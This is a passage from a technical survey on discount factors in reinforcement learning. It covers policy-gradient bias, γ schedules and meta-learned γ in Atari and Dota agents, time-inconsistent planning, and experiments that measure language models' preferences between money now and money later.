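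Swaroop, Pan and colleagues prove that, for an agent that plans with an estimated model, a lower γ regularises most strongly where the agent has the most data. This is a flaw because estimates based on more data need less correction. Using a γ of 0.9 instead of 0.99 is like adding one imaginary observation of the task ending for every ten real observations, so an action tried ten times gets one imaginary observation, while an action tried 1,000 times gets 100.

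### The missing factor in policy gradients

Many algorithms improve a policy by changing its parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient. At each step t, the update makes the chosen action more or less likely depending on the discounted return that follows. The correct gradient of the discounted objective also multiplies this update by γᵗ, because rewards after step t count for less when discounted from the start.

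Popular algorithms discount the future at each step but leave out the factor that would give later steps less weight. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out the error in one family of algorithms. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked all eight policy gradient algorithms in a widely used software library and found that none included the factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

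A small example shows that the resulting direction need not be the gradient of any function. An agent continues with probability p and otherwise stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q. Its expected return is pq without discounting and γpq with discounting.

| | Slope for p | Slope for q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of discounted return | γq | γp |
| Gradient of undiscounted return | q | p |
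| Usual update | γq | p |

The usual update is not the gradient of any function unless γ = 1. If it were, that function would rise by the same amount along any route from p = q = 0 to p = q = 1, but raising p first and then q gives a rise of 1, while raising q first gives a rise of γ.

The update can even lead to the worst available policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, an agent chooses twice between actions a and b. It cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in both.

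| | If it chose a | If it chose b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first choice | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for the second choice | −2 | 2 |
| Final reward, set by the second choice | 100 | −100 |

Always choosing a earns 99 in total, and always choosing b earns −99. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so a is also best for the discounted objective. But the usual update compares immediate rewards at both choices. The reward for a is higher by 2 at the first choice, and the reward for b is higher by 4 at the second, so the agent learns to choose b. Including the factor γᵗ in the update would remove the second comparison.

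This can also happen with γ = 0.99 if the rewards are further apart. Suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first, and the final reward comes 500 steps after that. The final reward then adds only 1.3 to the advantage of a at the second choice, so the update favours b by 2.7 there and by 0.7 overall. Yet the discounted return from the start is 0.51 for a and −0.51 for b.

The usual update is more accurately described as a biased method for raising undiscounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) writes undiscounted return as a weighted sum of discounted state values. In the example with p and q, the starting state has value γpq and weight 1, and the second state has value q and weight (1−γ)p, so the sum is pq. The usual update accounts for how the policy changes the values but ignores how it changes the weights, which creates a bias at most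 proportional to 1 − γ. For continuing tasks, Thomas linked the update to average reward, but this requires the strong assumption that the policy does not affect how often the agent visits each state.

Restoring the factor γ^t often makes learning worse. With γ = 0.99, step 500 would have a weight of 0.007, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* gives this as the intuitive reason for dropping the factor. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO beat a version with the factor restored in 8 of 12 tasks, even when they scored both by discounted return.

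They suspected that late steps help mainly by training the network's shared layers. To test this, they added a second policy that learned from late steps but never chose actions, and the corrected version improved in all eight tasks. They then reversed the sign of every reward after a certain step, such as step 59 for γ = 0.95, to make training on late steps misleading. Ordinary PPO did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of 12 tasks.

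Nota and Thomas prove their result only for the plain update. PPO and several other algorithms modify this update further, so the proof does not show what these algorithms optimise.

### Why language models usually train with γ = 1

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the model often receives a single reward at the end, such as a reward for a correct answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and developers rarely try other values. Every answer ends, so the return is finite even without discounting.

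A γ below 1 would also penalise long answers. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.61 if it has 500 tokens and 0.007 if it has 5,000. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that discounting weakens the signal that training depends on. Most convergence proofs for policy gradients assume γ < 1, so they do not cover γ = 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) provides an analysis for that case.

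The correct formula includes the factor γᵗ, so with γ = 0.999 it would give every token of the 5,000-token answer 0.007 of the reward. The usual update omits this factor, which gives the last token the full reward and the first token 0.007 of it. The model therefore learns least about its early decisions, such as which approach to try.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a separate discount factor, γ, for each type of reward. A low γ worked well for a penalty on repetition because it directed the penalty at the repeated words. A higher γ worked better for the correct-answer reward. With a lower one, the model quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer immediately.

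Some researchers want discounting to penalize long answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that reasoning models may need discounting because they can write very long answers even to "What is 2+3=". It proposes training with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers discounting to a fixed penalty per token because the fixed penalty can trap learning in poor solutions. However, it warns that accuracy may fall if a problem needs more reasoning than the effective horizon covers.

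*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a γ below 1 only to the reward for correctness and counts only reasoning tokens. If γ is close enough to 1, accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties. Suppose a model can answer correctly 90% of the time with 5,000 tokens or 80% of the time with 500. With γ = 0.9999, the short method is worth 0.76 and the long one 0.55. The long method is worth more only if γ is above about 0.99997.

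Discounting can hurt performance when longer outputs are better. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) describes a program, not a language model, that learns to write formulas for predicting share prices. Among five values of γ from 0.5 to 1, γ = 1 worked best because lower values encouraged the program to stop at shorter, simpler formulas.

### What γ reveals about an agent's goals

Designers may choose a low γ to reduce noise or overfitting, rather than because they want a short-sighted agent, and the agent's behaviour may not be short-sighted either. The Tetris player with a horizon of about seven moves cleared 20,000 lines, which takes about 50,000 pieces. Presumably a tidy board helps both in the next few moves and much later.

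In an actor-critic algorithm, the trained actor does not use γ when it chooses actions. Its training may not have maximised discounted return either, because implementations usually leave the factor γ^t out of the actor's update.

γ says more about what training could not easily teach. With γ = 0.99, a benefit 1,000 steps away hardly counts in the return that the agent learns from. If the agent nevertheless gives up reward now for such a benefit, it probably learned to do so from earlier signs of success or acquired the tendency in some other way.

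The discount factor γ is most like a goal when the agent controls how soon the reward arrives, as a language model does by choosing the length of its answer. A γ below 1 then directly favours shorter answers. But γ = 1 does not show that a language model is patient about events in the world, because γ applies to delays measured in tokens within an answer, not in days or years.

Giving the agent more data can help distinguish the two roles of γ. If γ only guards against overfitting, the value that gives the best undiscounted score should rise as the agent gets more data. If the designers care less about later rewards, the γ in their scoring rule should stay the same regardless of the amount of data.

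## Discount factors that change during training or over an agent's life

If a low γ mainly makes learning easier, designers have little reason to keep it low once the agent has learned something, so some training programs raise γ as they go. Each increase changes the problem the agent is learning to solve, but designers judge the finished agent by a fixed score. If γ instead expresses the agent's goal, changing it over the agent's life changes its preferences, and the agent may abandon its earlier plans.

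### Raising γ as training proceeds

An agent can learn better if its discount factor γ starts at 0 and is raised each time learning has had some success. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, trace this practice to a 1997 paper by Prokhorov and Wunsch.

In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) gradually raised γ while training DQN, a neural network that learns Atari games by Q-learning. Every 250,000 steps they multiplied 1 − γ by 0.98, which lengthened the effective horizon by about 2%. Since γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 increases, it must have started near 0.95, so the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

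The table compares this schedule with a constant γ of 0.99. The scores at 20 million steps are averages of five runs.

| Game | Constant γ, 20M steps | Rising γ, 20M steps | Constant γ, 50M steps | Rising γ, 50M steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
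| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | not reported | not reported | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

At 20 million steps the schedule was ahead in four of five games. By 50 million it was slightly behind in three of six, and its lead in Q*bert had shrunk from 64% to 8%, so much of the benefit was faster learning. The falling learning rate alone may explain why the last column looks best, because no run combined it with a constant γ. The 50-million-step comparison probably uses single runs, since its first two Enduro scores are identical to those of the first run in each set of five.

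The Seaquest average for the rising γ combines two runs that scored over 11,000 with three that scored about 2,575, less than any run with a constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues note that a low γ can reduce exploration and trap the agent. In one Seaquest run, the agent kept getting the same low score until they made it act at random more often. When they raised γ beyond 0.99, the network's value estimates became far too high and its scores dropped sharply.

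One reason to start training with a low γ is that a new network's value estimates are random, and γ determines how much of their error enters each update. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a robot that starts with γ = 0, so it first learns only immediate rewards. The program raises γ only when it refreshes the target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the estimates of future value, because the learning targets would otherwise shift too erratically. γ reaches its final value after 10,000 iterations.

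### Schedules in larger systems

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, use a repeating schedule for γ in BBF, an agent that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. BBF partly resets its network to random values every 40,000 gradient steps. Over the 10,000 gradient steps after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the horizon from 33 steps to 333. With eight gradient steps per step of play, this cycle repeats about twenty times in a run. A low initial γ suits a partly random network for the same reason it suits a new one, though lowering γ after each reset would make no sense if γ expressed a goal.

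The schedule did better than a constant γ on the benchmark's 26 games. BBF scored 1.045, where 1 is the human reference score, but this figure does not measure the effect of the schedule alone, because BBF also has a larger network and several other improvements.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, needed a much longer horizon because a match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the horizon in game time as 0.133/(1−γ) seconds, where 0.133 seconds is the length of a step. During ten months of training, OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 seconds (γ = 0.9978) to 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. OpenAI also reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997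 in an earlier training run, so that a reward's weight halved after five minutes instead of 46 seconds.

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons, up to 12 minutes, gave higher win rates against the original agent, though the gains diminished. A skilled agent can therefore make use of a longer horizon. The experiment did not include an agent trained with a long horizon from the start, so it does not show whether training should start with a short one.

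OpenAI Five's last horizon increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, may not have mattered. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds after about 20 days. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so they concluded that the increase to 840 seconds was not important.

### Learning γ by gradient descent

A schedule has to be set in advance. Xu and colleagues instead adjust γ during training with a method called meta-gradient learning. The agent's updates depend on γ, so the program can calculate how a slightly different γ would have changed the updated agent, and whether that change would have been an improvement:

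1. Update the agent's parameters on one batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. Differentiate this update with respect to γ. The result is how much each new parameter would change if γ were slightly higher.
3. Measure the updated agent on a second batch with an outer objective, which uses a fixed reference value γ′. Differentiate this measure with respect to the new parameters.
4. Multiply the two derivatives and add up the results over all parameters. This gives the slope of the outer objective with respect to γ. Move γ a little in the direction that improves the objective.

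The simplest case is an agent that only predicts returns. Suppose it values a state at 8, receives a reward of 1, and values the next state at 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9×10 = 10. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the target, the new estimate is 8.2. Raising γ by 0.01 would have raised the target by 0.1 and the new estimate by 0.01, so the derivative from step 2 is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

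Suppose the second batch has a return of 12 from the same state, measured with γ′ = 1. The squared error is (12 − 8.2)², and its slope with respect to the estimate is −2 × 3.8 = −7.6. Multiplying this by 1, the slope of the estimate with respect to γ, leaves −7.6, so a higher γ would have reduced the error. With a step size of 0.001, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.9076.

For an agent that chooses actions, the outer objective is the return from the second batch, calculated with γ′. The program raises γ if a higher γ would have made actions with better-than-expected returns more likely. In the Atari experiments, it accounted for only the effect of γ on the latest update, so it gave no credit to a value of γ that helped only after many updates.

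Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, using the IMPALA agent. The table shows median scores as a percentage of human performance, with games starting either from a position in a human player's game or after a random number of idle moves.

| Start of game | Reference γ′ | Constant γ, equal to γ′ | Learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human position | 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| Human position | 0.995 | 212% | 268% |
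| Idle moves | 0.99 | 192% | 281% |
| Idle moves | 0.995 | 257% | 276% |

Learning γ helped in every row, but so did raising the constant γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995. In games starting from human positions, the manual change added 68 points, while learning γ with a reference of 0.99 added 89. The designer still has to choose γ′, so the method automates a training setting but not the choice of objective.

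A changing γ also makes old value estimates wrong. For a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value doubles from 100 to 200 when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.995. Xu and colleagues therefore give the network the current γ as an input. Without that input, the median score with γ′ = 0.995 fell from 268% to 183%, below the 212% for a constant γ. Wang and colleagues prove for small tasks that exact updates can stay close to the correct values if the discount factors change slowly enough. The proof covers only discount factors that are set from outside rather than learned by the agent.

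Keeping the outer objective fixed prevents the learner from making its task easier by changing how it is evaluated. The AdaGamma method of Wang and colleagues is less strict. In its safety experiments, the reference discount moves slowly towards the average of the learned discount factors, and a separate penalty keeps those factors near a preset value. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) extends meta-gradients from learning γ to learning the whole update target, which a neural network computes.

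### Mixing ten horizons

Samiei and colleagues' agent learns ten tables of action values, each with its own discount factor, instead of changing a single γ. The discount factors range from 0.5 to 1. Nine of the corresponding horizons roughly double from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth is unlimited. A small network assigns the tables weights that depend on the state and add up to 1, and the agent acts on the weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum's undiscounted prediction error.

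The agent was tested on three grid tasks in succession, with 4,000 episodes per task and ten random seeds. Each task offers up to 40 points.

| Task | Rewards | Best single horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 and 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, and 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps, and eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps |

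The agent's returns stayed between 36 and 40, close to those of the best single discount factors. In the last task it collected the jackpot, worth 36, with every seed but often missed some of the small items. With five of the ten seeds, the network gave most weight in that task to discount factors that do poorly on their own. The agent still found the jackpot, though in some of these cases an agent using only the favoured factor did not.

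The weights are therefore a poor guide to the horizon a task requires. If all ten tables were exact, the undiscounted prediction error of the table with γ = 1 would be zero on average, and using the other tables would not improve on it. The weights on those other tables must reflect how accurate the estimates are at that point in training.

Whenever the task changed, the program restarted exploration and switched to a learning rate that the researchers had chosen for the new task, so the agent did not have to detect the change itself. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with other ways of adapting γ or tested it with neural networks.

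### Two rules for a factor that changes over life

Suppose now that γ is part of the goal and the agent's discount factor at step t is g(t). The agent may discount a reward by the product of the factors for the steps leading up to it, as with the state-dependent factors described earlier. Or it may apply its current factor to the whole future, so that at step t a reward at step n has weight g(t)^(n−t).

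For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4, with a discount factor of 0.95 at steps 0 to 2 and 0.85 at step 3.

| Rule | Values at step 0 | Values at step 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the factors | 85.7 and 80.2 | 100 and 93.5 | 100 at both steps |
| Apply the current factor throughout | 85.7 and 89.6 | 100 and 93.5 | 110 at step 0, then 100 |

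An agent that multiplies the factors takes the later 0.85 into account at step 0, so it keeps its plan, in line with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. An agent that applies its current factor to all future steps plans at step 0 as if it would always use 0.95.

An agent can also abandon its plan when its discount factor rises. If the factor instead goes from 0.85 to 0.95, an agent that applies its current factor to all future steps plans to take the 100 but later waits for the 110. The reversal occurs whenever the factor crosses 10/11.

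Training schedules apply the current γ to all future rewards, so the learner's ranking of plans can reverse as γ rises. These reversals do little harm when training consists of separate episodes, because the environment resets each time and the old plans are no longer needed. They could matter for an agent that learns over a single continuous lifetime, because it may be unable to undo a choice it made early with a low γ.

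### Playing against later selves

Gan and colleagues study agents that apply their current discount factor to the whole future and know how that factor will change. Like Lattimore and Hutter, they treat the agent at each time step as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

They illustrate this with an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on. The following rewards reproduce their result. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 4, move to B for 0 and return on the next step for 10, or move to C for 4 and then receive 3 at every later step.

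| First action | Factor 0.1 forever | Factor 0.8 forever | First player's value if later players use 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 4.44 | 20.0 | 4.10 |
| Go to B | 1.01 | 22.2 | 1.01 |
| Move to C | 4.33 | 16.0 | 4.33 |

The first two columns assume that the agent keeps staying in A or keeps moving back and forth between A and B. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.1 stays in A, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 goes to B. But the first player foresees that if it stays, the next player will leave for B and receive nothing on that step, so it moves to C, which neither constant agent would do. The later players then get 3 per step, which is worth 15 to them, although starting from A would have been worth 22.2.

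Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists but give no procedure for finding one. Gan and colleagues give an algorithm for discount factors that approach a limit. As in Blackwell's argument, policies that are not equally good at every γ tie at only finitely many values of γ, so if the limit is not one of those values, the best policy stops changing after some step T. All players from T onwards can use that policy. The algorithm then works backwards from step T to step 0, evaluating the later players' choices with each player's own discount factor, so the computation grows with the square of T.

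This becomes impractical if T is huge. Finding an equilibrium's first action remains EXPTIME-hard even if the discount factor changes only once, for example from a constant γ to 0 after step T. This result assumes that T is written in decimal or binary digits, so a 30-digit input can specify an enormous number of steps. The problem is no longer EXPTIME-hard if T is a fixed constant or if the input is as long as T itself.

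The proof also suggests that the difficulty does not come from disagreement between the players. It starts from an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor and a deadline T steps away. Finding this agent's best first action is already EXPTIME-complete. Gan and colleagues then give each state an exit with a large immediate reward and a larger penalty one step later. Players with a discount factor of 0 always take the exit, while earlier players avoid it, so the change in discount factor acts as the deadline.

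An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, exists even if the limit is a tie. The program treats the factors as constant once they are close enough to their limit, then works backwards from that point. It is fast if the factors settle quickly, but a single change at a distant step T still makes its running time exponential in the number of digits of T.

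## Time preferences of language models

The agents described so far discount because a designer gave them a discount function. Language models have no designer-specified discount rate for money, but they still answer when a user asks whether to take $100 today or $110 in a year. Researchers have fitted discount functions to such answers, but they disagree about how patient language models are and whether the models' choices follow a discount function.

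### From choices to a discount rate

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps. For the one-year delay, for example, they raised it from $101 to $120 a dollar at a time. They repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

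The discount rate follows from the sum at which the model switches from taking money now to waiting. If it takes $100 now over $104 in a year but waits for $105, its rate is between 3.9% and 4.9% a year. Because answers vary between runs, Fish and colleagues plot how often the model waits for each sum and find the interest rate that best fits this curve. A reliability score measures the fit, with 1 being perfect. A model that always picked the first option would wait half the time whatever the sum and score 0.5.

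Fifteen of the models also answered questions that included the user's interest rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%. They made the correct choice at least 94% of the time. Six models answered again with 36 different user names in the prompt, and the names had no significant effect on the rates.

The model's choices do not show what γ was used in its training, because that γ applies to delays in tokens and developers usually set it to 1. The test with stated interest rates also supports this, since the same trained model can discount at 1% or 20% depending on the prompt.

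### Steep discounting in early models

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a choice between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They asked each question 100 times and looked for the immediate sum at which the model chose each option half the time. Only three models passed a competence test, which required this sum to fall steadily as the delay grew and the model to choose some money over none. All three discounted more steeply than people had in classic experiments.

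*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether hyperbolic or exponential discount curves better fit language models' choices between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, although this comparison excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

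The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support this. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month reduces a reward five years away to 1/61 of its value, or 1.6%, while an exponential with a rate of 5% a year reduces it to 78%.

### Does a hyperbola fit newer models?

If a model discounts hyperbolically, its implied annual rate should fall steadily as the delay grows. Fish and colleagues report the rate for each delay, so we can check this. The last two rows of the table give the rates that two simple formulas predict.

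| Model or formula | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.25 per year | 24.7% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 16.2% |
| 1.3% for any delay, plus 9% a year | 24.6% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

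In 12 of the 16 models, the discount rate was higher at five years than at one year, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. GPT-5's rate hardly changed with delay, which is close to exponential discounting.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the least patient model at one month, but its discount rate had halved by six months, a much faster fall than under hyperbolic discounting. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with a small one-time penalty for any delay and a constant rate afterward, fits much better. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models allow for the cost and inconvenience of waiting. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, citing the risk of not being paid and the effort of tracking the payment for an extra $5.

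GPT-4o's discount rates follow the same pattern but are lower. A one-off penalty for delay would make a hyperbola fit better than an exponential, so it may also explain GPT-4o's discount curve in *Utility Engineering*.

### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-item questionnaire about money. The models' hyperbolic discount rates (k) were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward delayed by 30 days keeps 87% of its value at k = 0.005 and 72% at k = 0.013. Writing out its reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient but one with 8 billion more patient.

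Another experiment tested whether models take deadlines into account. In 960 prompts, a model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the user needed the money within one to five years, only the six-month option would pay in time, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the ten-year option in 47–53% of these cases. Its answers depended mainly on which option was listed first, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

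Of the 29 other models, only leading ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines.

When given no deadline, Qwen3-4B kept the same preference when the order of the options changed. A stable preference therefore does not show that a model is reasoning about time.

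Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its time preference. One of their methods copies the activity at one point in the network from one run to another and checks whether the model's choice changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half the network, with an especially large effect in layer 24. These layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so they are not specific to time.

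Adding a fixed pattern of activity to the network shifted the model's time preference. In layer 22, this made the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one about 3.4 times higher. A slightly stronger pattern made the model's writing worse.

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the models. Six of the nine models in the 2024 study failed its competence test, and even newer small models can be erratic. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often, but even their choices reflected the falling value of money over time only to a limited extent. A fitted discount rate means little for a model whose preferences are incoherent. But 15 of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested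 had reliability scores of at least 0.80.

The studies also compare models with different human data. Ross and colleagues used sums of up to $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a different questionnaire with its own human results. People discount small sums faster than large ones, so a model could look impatient compared with one group and patient compared with another.

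Even the two studies that found patient models report very different discount rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report values of k between one-eighth and one-third of the human value, or about 0.0016 to 0.0043 per day. A model with k in this range would give up $100 now only for at least $105 to $113 in 30 days. At the one-month rate in Fish and colleagues' test, GPT-5 would accept about $100.45. The prompts may explain some of this gap, because a model that chooses for a user may compare the offer with ordinary interest rates, as a financial adviser would.

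The language and framing of a prompt also affect a model's time preferences. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated somewhat steeper discounting for GPT in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that encouraged a focus on the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompts, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were choosing for. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also favoured the future when they answered as AI decision-makers.

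The effects of language and framing suggest that the models imitate human text. If imitation is the main cause of their time preferences, a language model may have no single discount rate. It could be patient when it gives financial advice and impatient when it plays a child.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

A test of persistence provides stronger evidence of imitation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one marshmallow and end the task, or keep waiting for two at the end. The study covered 84,540 runs with eight models.

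On average, 17.6% of runs ended early, including 6.2% that ended at the first step, so in about 11% of runs the model waited at first and then gave in. At any step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for models playing a child as for models playing an adult. Models that took the marshmallow early on mostly cited craving, while those that took it later more often cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely learned this pattern from how people write about self-control. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which describes a similar test, warns that such roles can bias a model's behaviour.

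An agent that waits at first and gives in later is inconsistent, but hyperbolic discounting cannot explain this. The single marshmallow is always available immediately, while the wait for two marshmallows gets shorter at every step. An agent that prefers to wait at the first step therefore has even more reason to wait later, under any discount function whose weights fall with delay.

Chance may explain much of why models took the marshmallow after the first step, because they ran with a setting that makes answers vary between runs. If a model had a 0.7% chance of taking the marshmallow at each step after the first, about 11% of all runs would end with the model taking it. However, some models took the marshmallow more often towards the end, so a constant chance does not fit all of them.

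### Adding the same delay to both rewards

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for the first half of a preference reversal. Each model chose between a small immediate reward and a larger later one, then between the same rewards with a long delay added to both. The models answered on a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other.

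The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the added delay makes the model more patient. The average score was 0.24, compared with 0 for random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.22, GPT-4o mini 0.03, and Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, 0.80.

A model can get a positive score without changing its choice. Moving from 6 to 5 on the scale scores 0.17, although the model still prefers the same option. An average of 0.24 could come from about 28% of answers moving from 7 to 1 while the others stayed the same, or from nearly every answer moving by one point. The test therefore shows that the added delay made most models more patient, but not how often their preferences reversed.

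In Halevy's terms, this is a test of stationarity, which does not show whether people will abandon a plan. A language model with fixed parameters and no memory gives the same distribution of answers to the same prompt on any day, so its preferences are almost automatically time invariant. If such a model violates stationarity, it is also time inconsistent. That inference fails if the model can see its earlier choice, as an agent on a long task usually can.

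### A fuller test of reversal

None of these studies has a model choose between two future rewards and then reconsider when the smaller one becomes available. A test that does so needs carefully chosen sums. The table gives the smallest payment that would persuade a model to wait an extra month instead of taking $100. All three discount functions give the same payment when the $100 is available today.

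| Discounting | $100 available today | $100 available in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 24.7% a year | $102.08 | $102.08 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per year | $102.08 | $101.67 |
| 1.3% for any delay, plus 9% a year | $102.07 | $100.75 |

An offer of $110 would not distinguish the three models, because all of them predict waiting for it on both dates. With $102, the exponential model predicts taking the $100 on both dates, while the other two predict choosing to wait when the $100 is a year away but taking it when it is available today. With $101, only the model with the one-off charge predicts different choices on the two dates.

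The test could have four steps:

1. Find the smallest payment for which the model will wait a month, with the $100 available today and then with a year added to both dates. Vary the order and wording of the options, and check that the model can follow a stated interest rate.
2. If the two payments differ, choose a sum between them. In a simulated task with a calendar, ask the model to choose between $100 in 12 months and this sum in 13.
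3. Move the calendar forward 12 months and let the model choose again. In some runs, keep its earlier choice in the text it can see, and in others remove it.
4. In separate runs, offer the model a chance to make its first choice final for a small fee, or to pay the same fee to keep the right to change it.

If the payments in step 1 are the same, the model behaves like an exponential discounter over these dates. If a year's delay lowers the payment and the model later switches to the $100 even when shown its earlier choice, it has reversed its preference and abandoned its plan. If it switches only when the earlier choice is missing, seeing that choice keeps it to its plan, perhaps only because language models tend to repeat what is already in the text.

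The added delay could also make the model less patient. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes experiments in which people sometimes became less patient, more often when the delays were short. The analysis should therefore count changes in both directions. Similar numbers of changes in each direction would suggest random variation.

The fees in step 4 help separate impatience from uncertainty. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends checking whether people prefer commitment or flexibility. A naive agent would pay for neither, whereas a model that pays to make its choice final is acting like a sophisticated agent. A model that pays to keep its options open may instead expect to learn something, such as whether the user will need the money sooner.
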